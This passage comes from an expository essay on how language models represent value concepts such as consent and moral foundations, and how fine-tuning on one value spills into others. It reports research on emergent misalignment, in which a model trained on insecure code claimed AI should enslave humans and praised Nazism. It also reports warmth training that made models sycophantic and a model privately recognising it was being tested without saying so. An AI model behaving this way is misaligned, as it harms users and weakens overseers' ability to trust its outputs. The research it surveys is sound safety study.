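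The biggest reason for caution is that untrained networks with random settings had a higher average CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612) on the same test. Much of the raw similarity must therefore come from the models' shared design. The results still show that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that two models will reach the same verdict. Pairs of models were slightly more alike internally when they gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906).

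### Does a network keep a concept it has formed?

Comparisons of finished networks don't show how a concept changes during training. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked this out exactly for a simple network that learns about squares and circles, each either red or blue. Subtracting the network's average vector for red circles from its average for red squares gives a direction that stands for shape, and doing the same for the blue ones gives another. The encoding is clean if the two directions are parallel, because a probe trained to tell shape from red examples then also works on blue ones. Yang and colleagues measure this by α, the cosine of the angle between the directions, which is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are at right angles.

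Two patterns in the network's activity determine α. One depends on shape alone, and the other on the combination of shape and colour. If ν is the strength of the combined pattern divided by the strength of the shape pattern, then

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν).

A network that starts with small weights learns the stronger pattern much faster. If that is shape, the shape pattern pulls far ahead, ν falls almost to zero, and the encoding becomes nearly perfect. Then the shape pattern's growth slows, because it has already removed most of the error it can remove, and the combined pattern catches up. The encoding overshoots its final level and then declines to

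α_final = (1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ)),

where νₓ and νᵧ are the same ratio measured in the inputs and in the targets that the network has to predict. For example, if νₓ is 0.5 and νᵧ is 0.08, the final α is about 0.67. A probe that made 2.3% errors when it moved from red to blue at the peak would then make about 9%, if nothing else changed.

The data determine the final level, but smaller starting weights bring the peak closer to 1 and make it last longer. Each tenfold reduction in the weights extends the peak by roughly the same amount of time. A developer who checked the encoding during the peak could easily think it was permanent.

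The exact solution depends on strong simplifications, such as an output layer that is always at its best setting, but experiments support some of its predictions. In a deep image network learning coloured shapes, the measure rose to a peak and then levelled off well below 1. In small image networks, the peak was lower when the starting weights were larger. Nobody has shown the same rise and fall for a value concept in a language model. Yang and colleagues note that next-word prediction provides noisier targets than hand-designed labels, so there is no reason to expect a perfect final encoding.

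A network can keep a concept even as α declines. It can still tell squares from circles in both colours, but it does so a little differently in each. The same could happen with consent in hospitals and in shops. The rules differ, so a better predictor may need two directions where it used to have one, and this drift could be benign. But if developers had used hospital cases to find a direction for consent when α peaked, and trained the system to value whatever lay along it, that value would fit shops less well as training went on.

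### Concepts that matter at their edges

The similarity measures reveal very little about how networks represent the few cases where someone says yes without validly consenting, which are the cases people need the concept of consent for. Suppose that a network's activity consists of 100 equally strong directions, one of which distinguishes valid consent from merely saying yes. If a second network has the other 99 but lacks that one, the CKA between them is still √0.99, or about 0.995, even though the second network has no concept of valid consent.

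Comparing networks by shared neighbours can also miss differences in how they treat a concept. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, explain why neighbours match better than distances. In their model, each item has a small set of attributes that every network represents, but with different weights. Items that share many attributes end up close together in any good network. A drunk patient's signature might share 19 of its 20 attributes with a sober patient's, so two networks would both place the signatures side by side. The neighbour measure would count this as agreement, even if only one network gave drunkenness enough weight to treat the signatures differently.

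Conversely, low overall agreement between vision and language models doesn't show that they differ on any particular concept. Two networks could arrange most cases differently and still place the boundary of consent in the same place, since a boundary needs only one direction out of many.

The problem is worse for rare cases. Bangachev and colleagues compared language models with models built to produce vectors for text, and found that the models agreed more about common English words than about rare ones. The disagreement seemed to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, as random error does when a sample grows. If the same rule holds for situations, one that appears 100 times less often in the training data would have about ten times as much noise in its representation. More data should reduce this noise, as the reply to the shared-data objection predicts, but the rarest situations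 would still be the last to reach a low level of noise.

The chemistry results suggest that developers could be misled if they check an unfamiliar case by seeing whether several models give the same answer. The chemistry models became more alike overall on molecules that none of them handled well. If five language models all classified some new kind of agreement as consent, they might be applying what consent requires, or they might all be responding only to the fact that someone said yes.

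## Do language models draw value concepts where people draw them?

Comparisons of whole networks reveal little about any single value concept. Researchers can learn more by choosing a concept in advance and looking for it inside a language model. Three 2026 studies did this for concepts such as care, fairness, equality and courage. None looked for consent or welfare, although care, which covers people's dislike of others' suffering, is close to welfare.

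### Five foundations in two groups

Two of the studies use Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed. According to the theory, moral judgment draws on at least five innate concerns: care (suffering and cruelty), fairness (justice, rights and cheating), loyalty (standing by one's group), authority (respecting legitimate leaders and traditions) and sanctity (purity and disgust). Its supporters later added liberty, which is about oppression.

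The theory also predicts that these concerns fall into two kinds. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people into groups. If this is right, loyalty should have more in common with authority than with care. Some psychologists reject the whole scheme and think people judge an act wrong when they see it as harming someone.

The theory describes where people supposedly draw lines within morality, and researchers can compare that description with a network that learned by prediction. But the description may be wrong about people. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which the relations between the foundations vary a lot from one society to another. A model that doesn't separate the foundations into the two groups may therefore still resemble many people.

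### Reading a concept and pushing on it

To find a direction for care, researchers can have a model read many descriptions of cruelty and many comparison texts, and then subtract one average from the other:

v = (average activity on texts about care) − (average activity on comparison texts).

They can score any new text by h · v, where h is the model's activity when it reads the text and v is the direction. A trained probe scores text the same way, except that training chooses the direction that best separates the two sets of examples. Training also sets a threshold, and the probe classifies a text as being about care if it scores above that threshold.

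If the scores are accurate for new texts, the model's activity contains information about care, but the model may not use that information. Similarly, a listener can often tell from someone's accent where they grew up, even though the speaker doesn't rely on the accent to know this.

Steering tests whether the direction v influences the model's answers by adding a multiple of v to the model's activity as it runs. If the model then rates cruelty as more serious, activity in that direction can affect its answers. But this doesn't show that the model normally relies on the direction, because steering can produce activity that never occurs otherwise.

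### What prediction supplies

Yu and colleagues tested seven pairs of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each pair included a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version further trained to be an assistant. For each moral foundation, they used about 200 one-sentence scenarios, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. The comparison scenarios described behaviour that was unconventional but not immoral.

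They then used the directions to score Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In the typical base model, the authority direction worked best, scoring a post about authority above a comparison post 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Loyalty worked worst, at 56%. The best base model averaged 66% across the five foundations. These figures show a weak match, even at the layers where each direction worked best, though Yu and colleagues conclude that the models' moral concepts align with human judgments. The method may partly explain the weak match, since it used only the model's activity at the end of each post.

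Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, got a much cleaner separation with easier material. The study used three small base models from the OLMo family and trained a probe for each of six foundations, including liberty. Each probe learned from 32 pairs of sentences, each matching a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. In the smallest model, every probe classified all its test sentences correctly in at least one layer. But each foundation had only 16 test sentences, so the true accuracy could be as low as 79%.

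The directions are more informative than the accuracy. Reblitz-Richardson measured the cosine of the angle between each pair of directions. The average for the six foundations was 0.26, or an angle of about 75°. For six non-moral concepts, including tense, topic and sentiment, it was 0.013, or about 89°. So the model has more than a single direction for "immoral", but the foundations share something that the non-moral concepts don't.

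What they share may be emotional charge, since cruelty and betrayal are both upsetting to read about. Sentiment was the only emotional concept among the non-moral ones, and measuring how much emotional concepts have in common would take a set of them, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges.

The structure appeared early in training. Across 37 snapshots of the smallest model, the average cosine rose from 0.06 at the start to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, when the probes were already 97% accurate. It then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000, while accuracy hardly changed. This means the average angle between foundations grew by about 3°, which a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed.

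Yu and colleagues found that later training sharpened the separation between the foundations in Llama and Mistral models, but usually weakened it or left it about the same in Qwen2.5 models. Similarly, Claude learned the concepts behind its emotion vectors through prediction, and later training changed how active they were.

### The predicted groups did not appear

Neither study found care and fairness on one side and loyalty, authority and sanctity on the other.

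| | Prediction | Yu and colleagues | Reblitz-Richardson |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loyalty and authority** | close together | very close in all 14 models | the closest pair at a middle layer |
| **Fairness** | closer to care than to authority | closer to authority in 12 of 14 models | slightly closer to authority at a middle layer |
| **Sanctity** | close to loyalty and authority | far from the others in 12 of 14 models | most often in a cluster with care |

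Reblitz-Richardson also tested whether directions within the predicted groups were more alike than directions in different groups. The test compared the predicted division with every other way of splitting six foundations into two groups of three. There are only ten such divisions, so even if the predicted one had come out best, the probability of that happening by chance would have been 1 in 10. The test therefore couldn't meet the usual significance threshold of 1 in 20.

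At the middle layer in the table, the cosines average 0.265 for pairs within the predicted groups and 0.260 for pairs across them, so there is no sign of a strong division. A small effect could be hidden in the noise, because each probe had so few training pairs that individual cosines are imprecise.

The studies seem to disagree about sanctity, and their methods may explain why. Yu and colleagues scored Reddit posts along a direction contrasting two foundations and measured how far apart the scores were. Reblitz-Richardson measured the angle between directions that each contrasted one foundation with neutral text. The studies also used different model families, and only one study included liberty.

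The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. In the first two models Yu and colleagues analysed, sanctity was far from every other foundation but closest to care. A clustering method could easily put two such outlying concepts together. The pairing in the OLMo models also wasn't very stable, since at the middle layer sanctity was closer to authority (0.30) than to care (0.23).

It is less clear why fairness, loyalty and authority end up close together. Yu and colleagues suggest that training a model to be helpful and follow instructions could merge them, and the three were especially close in some of the assistants. But fairness was also closer to authority than to care in six of the seven base models, so most of the pattern must come from prediction.

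Reblitz-Richardson attributes the structure to statistical patterns in the training text. Care and sanctity, for example, both involve protecting something vulnerable, so people may write about them in similar ways. This explanation is plausible, since base models learn only from text, but Reblitz-Richardson infers it from the directions without measuring the text.

If the foundations were strong natural joints in moral language, we might expect a model's activity to fall into the same groups without any labels. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by running clustering algorithms on a 7-billion-parameter model's activity on moral sentences. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the foundations and 0 is chance, the best result was 0.03. Clustering picks up the largest differences between sentences, which may be differences of style or subject, so it can miss a real but less prominent division.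 Still, the probes found the foundations only because they were trained on labels for them.

The direction also depends heavily on the examples used to find it. Reblitz-Richardson computed new directions for the same model from 30 scenarios that psychologists had written and tested on people. The cosine between the original and new directions for care was 0.19, and across the six foundations it ranged from 0.07 to 0.21. By the same method, the original directions for different foundations had an average cosine of 0.41 with each other at a nearby layer. The original direction for care was therefore probably more like the original direction for fairness than like the new direction for care. The new directions were noisy because there were only five scenarios per foundation, and this would lower the cosines between old and new. Still, a developer who wanted to build a safeguard on a care direction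 would first have to choose which examples to compute it from.

### From definitions to decisions

People learn what courage means partly from definitions and partly from stories about brave acts. *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six language models connect the two for ten values: patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest.

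The researchers trained the probes only on abstract discussions of each value, in which GPT-4o had scored each word's relevance to the value from 0 to 6. They then applied the probes to concrete events. In one story about curiosity, children find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, but the word "curiosity" never appears. In all six models, the probe for a value scored higher on stories about that value than on stories about other values. The same happened when the models explained a choice between two actions, such as searching for treasure or going home safely.

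This is good evidence that the models represent more than the name of a value, because a probe that detected only the word "curiosity" would have found nothing in the diary story.

Steering a model's activity toward equality made it more likely to classify an event as being about equality and to choose the action that favoured equality. Puzzlingly, it had no noticeable effect on whether the model classified an abstract passage as being about equality. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors.

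A simpler explanation is that the abstract passages were too easy. Nearly all of them were obviously relevant or obviously irrelevant, while the team had removed the most clear-cut events and choices from the concrete tests. Suppose steering multiplies the odds of a "relevant" answer by 2.7. A model that started at 50% would move to 73%, but one that started at 99% would move only to 99.6%, a change too small to see on a graph. If this is right, a small change in a value feature would affect borderline cases first and barely affect clear ones.

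Yu and colleagues steered their models toward each foundation and measured the effect with a questionnaire about moral priorities. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, they found a layer where stronger steering steadily raised the matching score. The effects varied widely. In one Llama assistant, steering toward care raised the care score about six times as fast as steering toward authority raised the authority score.

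A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activity into many narrower features, only a few of which are active at once. Steering with the ten features closest to the authority direction was almost six times as effective as steering with the direction itself. So the model did contain something that could change its answers about authority, but the average of 200 scenarios had captured little of it.

The team also tested whether steering carried over to a questionnaire based on a different theory of values. They steered the models away from authority and toward care, which should strengthen values such as benevolence and weaken values such as conformity. The answers moved in the predicted direction in 76% of 84 comparisons. Chance would give about half, but many of the comparisons overlap, so this is weaker evidence than 84 independent comparisons would provide. In one base model, every comparison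 went against the prediction. Answers to a separate question about political views moved as predicted in only 4 of 14 models.

Questionnaires also don't measure how a model acts. After steering, a model may rate kindness as more important without treating anyone more kindly. Yu and colleagues note that they didn't comprehensively test for side effects in ordinary use.

### Where does the line fall?

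A direction can rank cases correctly without showing where a concept stops. Reblitz-Richardson applied probes trained on short statements to longer descriptions of moral dilemmas. When each dilemma was paired with a matching neutral sentence, the probes' directions ranked the dilemma higher more than 90% of the time. But when the probes classified each text by itself, those for authority and loyalty did little better than chance, because the thresholds set on short statements were in the wrong place for the longer descriptions.

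A system that needs permission before it acts has to decide whether an agreement counts as valid consent. Ranking agreements by how close they are to valid consent isn't enough for this, because the system also needs a threshold. If the right threshold is different for a hospital form and a chat message, a probe that works well on one could accept invalid consent on the other.

The studies also avoided cases that people find hard to classify. Yu and colleagues kept only Reddit posts that labellers had confidently assigned to a single foundation. They had a language model write most of their scenarios, and told it to leave threats, physical harm and anyone in a position of authority out of the ones about emotional harm. Zhang and colleagues contrasted statements about patriotism with unrelated sentences, such as a description of children playing beside a pond. A probe can separate these two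 sets without distinguishing patriotism from obedience or from hostility to foreigners.

These choices make sense for finding a concept, because mixed examples would blur the direction. But they can't show where its edge is. Suppose that valid consent and "said yes" differ in 1 case in 20, and a researcher tests a probe on 16 ordinary cases. The chance that none of the 16 separates the two concepts is

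0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44.

A probe for "said yes" would then have a 44% chance of scoring perfectly as a probe for consent. The chance would probably be higher if the researcher dropped the cases the labellers disagreed on.

Most of the features that Yu and colleagues examined were sensible, and features for care distinguished physical suffering from emotional distress. But one feature linked to authority responds to mentions of assistants, such as an "assistant professor", and one linked to sanctity responds to text about health and disease. These features have some connection to rank or purity, but neither is a moral concept. They remained linked to authority and sanctity even after experts checked the labels against examples of the text that activates each feature.

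Dilemmas are the hardest cases in the three studies because each one puts two foundations in conflict. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's examples, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony. For each pair of foundations, the study trained a new probe on dilemmas between them and measured how much of its direction could be reproduced by combining the two foundations' original directions. The combination reproduced about 12% on average, compared with 4% for pairs of unrelated foundations.

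Reblitz-Richardson thinks some of the remaining 88% represents the conflict itself, but also acknowledges that much of it probably reflects differences between a story and a short statement. Either way, researchers who know a model's directions for care and authority know little about how it represents a conflict between them, and nothing about which one it will favour.

### Whose boundary is it?

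Even a probe that matched people's judgments on hard cases could be detecting something that the model never uses when it acts. This is a real concern, because removing the activity that predicted right answers changed very few of those answers in Usama and Chang's experiments. Reblitz-Richardson removed individual foundation directions from a model and found that its text about those foundations changed. But the study treats this result as preliminary, and it didn't test whether removing a random direction would have a similar effect.

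The agreement between models and people could come directly from human text, like the agreement between models in the shared-data objection. An accurate probe for cruelty therefore wouldn't refute shapelessness, because the model learned from people who already shared the evaluative outlook.

Language models also wrote much of the test material. GPT-4o wrote and scored the discussions of values for Zhang and colleagues, and Claude wrote the sentence pairs for Reblitz-Richardson. If those models' concept of fairness is slightly wrong, a probe can reproduce the error and still get a perfect score. Comparisons with human judgments are more trustworthy, and the main one, which used Reddit posts, produced the weakest match.

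The two missing groups count against the idea that the models just copied their moral categories from the literature on Moral Foundations Theory. Psychologists have written a great deal about the theory, and some of it is presumably in the training data, so models that copied from it would probably have the two groups as well. The models seem to have learned mostly from the way people use moral language, which doesn't follow the theory closely.

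### How far can anyone read a model?

Researchers disagree about how much of a network they will ever be able to explain. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks completely by breaking them into components and describing how the components interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that the team now focuses on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more of what matters. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and use tools that read internal activity.

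Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), at the company Goodfire, are more optimistic about interpreting individual neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, they found that single neurons are rarely active, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that researchers can predict when they will fire. That would help someone trace how a model reaches a verdict about consent, but a list of well-described neurons doesn't show where the concept's boundary lies.

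Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method without this limit. One copy of a language model describes the model's internal activity in words, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to contain information about the activity. When Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

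A method like this could show that a model had detected a patient's confusion before accepting her signature. But its output is in ordinary language, and value words can be ambiguous in important ways. The description "the patient has consented" may mean that the model checked that she understood the treatment, or only that it registered her saying yes.

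## When training targets one value, which concept does the model pick up?

Developers usually give a model a value by training it on examples of the behaviour they want, and almost any set of examples fits more than one concept. Conversations in which an assistant asks before acting could teach a model to respect consent, to be polite, or just to wait until someone says yes. To find out which concept the training changed, researchers have to test the model on behaviour that the examples didn't cover.

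### Sixty-six values, one at a time

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind. They reduced Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, to 66 values that a model can show or violate in a single reply. The list includes giving honest feedback on creative work, respecting a user's choice after raising concerns, being considerate toward third parties, and leaving out padding. Some of these are closer to style than to ethics. Neither consent nor welfare is on the list, although a few of the values come close.

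The team used two methods to train a separate copy of each of four base models on each value. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, two from the Olmo family and two from the Qwen family. In supervised fine-tuning, the copy learned to imitate 5,000 replies that showed the value. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learned from 4,000 pairs of replies to favour the one that fitted the value better. The main comparisons use only the 49 values that existing preference data covered well enough.

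Each copy then responded to scenarios in which two of the 66 values conflict. In one, a gardener with no time for research demands a definite yes or no about pruning roses before a frost, which makes it hard to be both direct and cautious about local conditions. There were 11,188 scenarios, and another language model scored how well each response fitted the values at stake.

Let a be the base model's average score for value v₂, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let a′ be the score of a copy trained on value v₁. The effect of training on v₁ is then

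G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

If the score rises from 0.6 to 0.8, G is 0.5, because training closed half of the remaining gap. If it falls from 0.6 to 0.3, G is −0.5, because the model lost half of its original score. The results for each model and training method form a table with 49 rows for the values trained and 66 columns for the values tested.

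Training mostly worked as intended, closing on average between 26% and 42% of the gap for the target value, depending on the model and method. But it also changed other values. In the smaller Qwen model trained with DPO, the average effect on the target was 0.33, and the average size of the effect on other values, up or down, was 0.18. The most negative effect was −0.79, which means training on one value removed about four-fifths of the model's adherence to another.

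### A map that the definitions don't show

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict this spillover before training. One method used a small language model to turn the written definitions of the values into vectors and compared them. Another compared directions in the base model's activity. The team found a direction for each value by contrasting replies that supported the value with replies that opposed it, much as other researchers had done for the moral foundations. If two values had similar directions, training on one should help the other.

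The similarity of the definitions barely predicted the spillover, with a rank correlation of only 0.05. The similarity of internal activity reached 0.45. Neither could have reached 1, because similarity is the same in both directions and spillover needn't be. For example, training for honesty might reduce tact more than training for tact reduces honesty. Liu and colleagues put the ceiling for any symmetric measure at about 0.89.

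The small sentence model predicted the spillover considerably better when the team gave it example replies instead of definitions, so at least part of the problem with the definitions is that one line leaves out how a value shows up in behaviour. The model may also be a poor judge of what the definitions mean, and a person reading them might have done better. Even with example replies, the correlation was 0.45, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings.

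The pattern of similarity between values was also consistent across models. Liu and colleagues compared results from the eight combinations of model and training method, and found an average correlation of 0.84 between the similarity tables and 0.76 between the spillover tables. This suggests that the models relate values to one another in similar ways, and that these relations differ from those the definitions would imply.

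However, the correlations behind the 0.76 figure vary widely. Spillover correlated at 0.87 to 0.94 between different models trained by the same method, but at only 0.60 to 0.69 between the two methods applied to the same model. The methods also used different data, since the DPO pairs came from existing collections and a Qwen model wrote the replies for supervised fine-tuning. Much of the agreement between models may therefore come from shared training examples, which is the shared-data objection on a smaller scale. A reply that someone picks because it is more honest will often be blunter too, and a model trained on many such replies will learn both traits.

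Two models can largely agree on which values are similar and still group them differently. Liu and colleagues took 266 values that had come up in real conversations with Claude and sorted them by how similar they were inside one model into four groups, which they called attunement, rigor, stewardship and integrity. When they repeated this with a second model, the similarities between values correlated at 0.82 with those in the first, but the groupings matched at only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. If there were wide gaps between kinds of values, clustering should have produced the same groups both times. The values seem to be spread out fairly continuously, so small differences decide where one group ends and the next begins.

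The scenarios also provide little evidence about where the boundaries of the concepts lie, because each one forces a choice between two values. A copy that becomes less honest in these tests may have the same concept of honesty as before but give honesty less weight.

The map still has a practical use. Liu and colleagues trained 64 copies of one model, each on a set of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated those values into the conversation and checked whether the model went on to violate them too. The copies kept to their values better when those values were closer together on the internal map, with a correlation of 0.43. Closeness between the values' definitions showed no clear relation to how well they did so.

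### From insecure code to bad advice

The best-known case of spillover comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and didn't mention it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also started giving disturbing answers to questions unrelated to programming. It claimed that AI should enslave humans, offered illegal advice and praised Nazi ideology. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On eight test questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none for the original model. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

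Training on secure code didn't have this effect. More surprisingly, neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for teaching, so the code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intent the examples imply. Slipping a security hole into a stranger's program betrays them in a way that supplying one for a lesson doesn't.

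The effect also appeared in a base model, so it doesn't depend on assistant training. The model seems to have learned the connection between bad code and bad advice through prediction. The measurement is rougher here because the base model answered everything with code, so the researchers had to put their questions inside a programming task.

The model could have fitted the training data equally well by learning to write insecure code and otherwise behaving as before. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues argue in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026) that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. Independent results in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) are consistent with this. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the learning schedule for one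 narrow dataset and found no strong run that fitted the training data at least as well and was better behaved in general. A narrow solution may still exist, because changing the schedule is only one way to look for it.

The extra complexity of a narrow lesson could explain the difference. If a network already has a direction for harmful answers, it can learn the broad lesson just by strengthening that direction. The narrow lesson also requires a condition that switches off this change whenever the subject isn't code. Because the training data contain only code, learning that condition wouldn't improve the network's performance in training.

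### Length, format and taste

Several researchers doubt that emergent misalignment reveals a general concept of badness, partly because models may be responding to superficial features of the examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice about the same questions, then on the risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to undo the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice hardly affected the model. This could easily be taken to show that good behaviour is a stable state to which a model returns.

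But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the apparent immunity disappeared, and they could easily misalign the model again. They used one model and mostly one subject, but the result is a good warning about proxies. The researchers thought they were teaching safe advice, but the effect they first saw depended on teaching long answers.

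Li and colleagues found that the misalignment is also less general than the striking examples suggest. Before the harmful training, they measured how close 822 questions that people had put to chatbots were to the training data inside the original model. After training, questions that had been closer to the data got worse answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure uses averages over groups of up to 20 questions, at the layer that gave the best result, so it overstates how well closeness predicts a single answer. Still, if a model had acquired a general tendency to do harm, its answers should be about equally bad regardless of how close the questions were to the data. When Li and colleagues instead instructed models to be evil, they found no consistent relation with distance.

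The format of the examples also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment as the advice versions. They then extracted a direction for misalignment from each trained model and compared the directions.

| Model family | First training set | Second training set | Average cosine |
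|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice | Risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice | Insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice | Unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice | The same medical advice written as code | 0.46 |

The two Qwen results are hard to reconcile with the idea that training moved the model along a direction for moral badness. Training on unpopular tastes, including a harmless fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, moved the model in nearly the same direction as training on dangerous medical advice. Training on the dangerous advice in code, where it is just as dangerous, moved the model in a noticeably different direction. What the tastes and the medical advice share looks more like giving people answers they wouldn't want, in the style of a chat.

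Removing these directions confirmed that the datasets had different effects. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%.

The term "misaligned" also covers many kinds of behaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They scored eight kinds of behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination, dangerous advice and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. Control models trained on good answers to the same questions hardly changed, so the harmful answers caused the misalignment.

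Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had become worse. If training only increased one internal quantity for "bad", we would expect a given model to get worse in roughly the same ways whatever the dataset. Some of the differences could come from comparing different models, or from chance, since Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once. But they also cite earlier work in which insecure code led to seeking control and violating privacy, while incorrect advice led to harmful recommendations. This suggests several related faults that tend to occur together, each with its own pattern.

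### Warmth and conspiracy theories

Training a model to have a good trait can also teach it a related trait that nobody wanted. Liu and colleagues cite the finding that training for empathy can make a model more likely to promote conspiracy theories. The finding comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged, and then trained five models on the rewritten replies.

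The warm models made more mistakes on every test. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions and 5.4 points on questions about conspiracy theories and disinformation. The average increase was about 7.4 points, but it grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects him, while the warm one tells him he is right.

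Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models gave shorter replies, but allowing for length reduced the average increase only to about 7 points, so this result doesn't have the weakness Rao and colleagues found in their own. Most of the warm models did as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often. The team also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'.

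So warmth in particular seems to be responsible. A likely reason is that people often soften the truth to be kind, so warmth and agreement occur together in the text that models learn from, and a predictor learns them as closely related. The training examples also made the two hard to separate, because the researchers' definition of warm language included validating what the user feels. A good therapist can be warm while disagreeing, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest adding examples of that kind. It is still unclear whether this would preserve both qualities.

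Although the experiment didn't teach the models that accuracy was unimportant, it changed how they used facts when someone might be upset. They still passed ordinary tests of those facts.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers train a model in several stages, so the concept it picks up in one stage may depend on what it already values. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents simple enough to test thoroughly. Each agent learned by reinforcement to reach a coloured shape in a maze, such as a blue cross. Most were then trained on a different goal, such as a red cross. An agent rewarded for reaching a blue cross could have learned to pursue the colour or the shape. To find out which, Brown and Young put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They did this for 276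 pairs, including colours and shapes that no agent had been trained to reach.

The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. A single ranking of the objects, estimated from some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. Shape usually influenced choices more than colour did, in line with earlier findings about this type of image network. Crosses attracted the agents most, and the colour black attracted them least. The reward was the same for all of these features, so the differences came from which features the network learns more easily.

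Features from the first stage kept their value after the second, even when the second stage did not reward them. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became stronger, and the agent learned to value the new feature much less than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain this with a small model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Roughly speaking, training raises the value of the goal object until it reaches a fixed level. The increase is divided between the goal's features according to how easily the network learns each one. In a simplified case with no confusion between features, the change in a feature i of the goal is

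Δvᵢ = (L − current value of the goal) × eᵢ / (sum of e over the goal's features),

where L is the fixed level and eᵢ is how easily the network learns feature i.

Suppose that L is 4 and that a shape is three times as easy to learn as a colour. After training on blue crosses, "cross" is worth 3 and "blue" is worth 1. A red cross is then already worth 3, so a second stage of training on red crosses adds only 1, which raises "cross" to 3.75 and "red" to 0.25. The agent now values a blue cross at 4.75 and a red one at 4, although its most recent training rewarded only red crosses. If the stages had come in the opposite order, it would favour red crosses.

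The full model also allows for features that the network confuses with each other. After Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the choices of agents with two stages fairly well. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full one, so order has an effect but explains only a small part of the differences between agents. A version that used only the latest stage did worse. These results come from one kind of network in one kind of maze, with one training run for each sequence, and nobody knows how far they apply to language models.

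If it does carry over, it would make consent harder to teach. Saying yes is part of every valid consent, just as the cross is part of both goals in the example, and it is easy to learn. If early training led a system to value getting a yes, it would already assign most of the right value to cases of properly informed consent. A later stage that rewarded only those cases would therefore teach it to give very little weight to understanding. To increase that weight, the later stage would have to include cases where people say yes without understanding, and withhold the reward in them.

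### Joint or coarser neighbour?

Emergent misalignment can be read in two ways. On the hopeful reading, good and bad are natural joints for the model. It has learned from human text that betraying a user, giving dangerous advice and praising tyrants belong together, so training it on one makes the whole class more likely. This would make training on insecure code risky, but it would also mean that training on a few kinds of good behaviour should spread just as widely. Liu and colleagues cite work in which training on specific positive traits led to good behaviour on a variety of tests.

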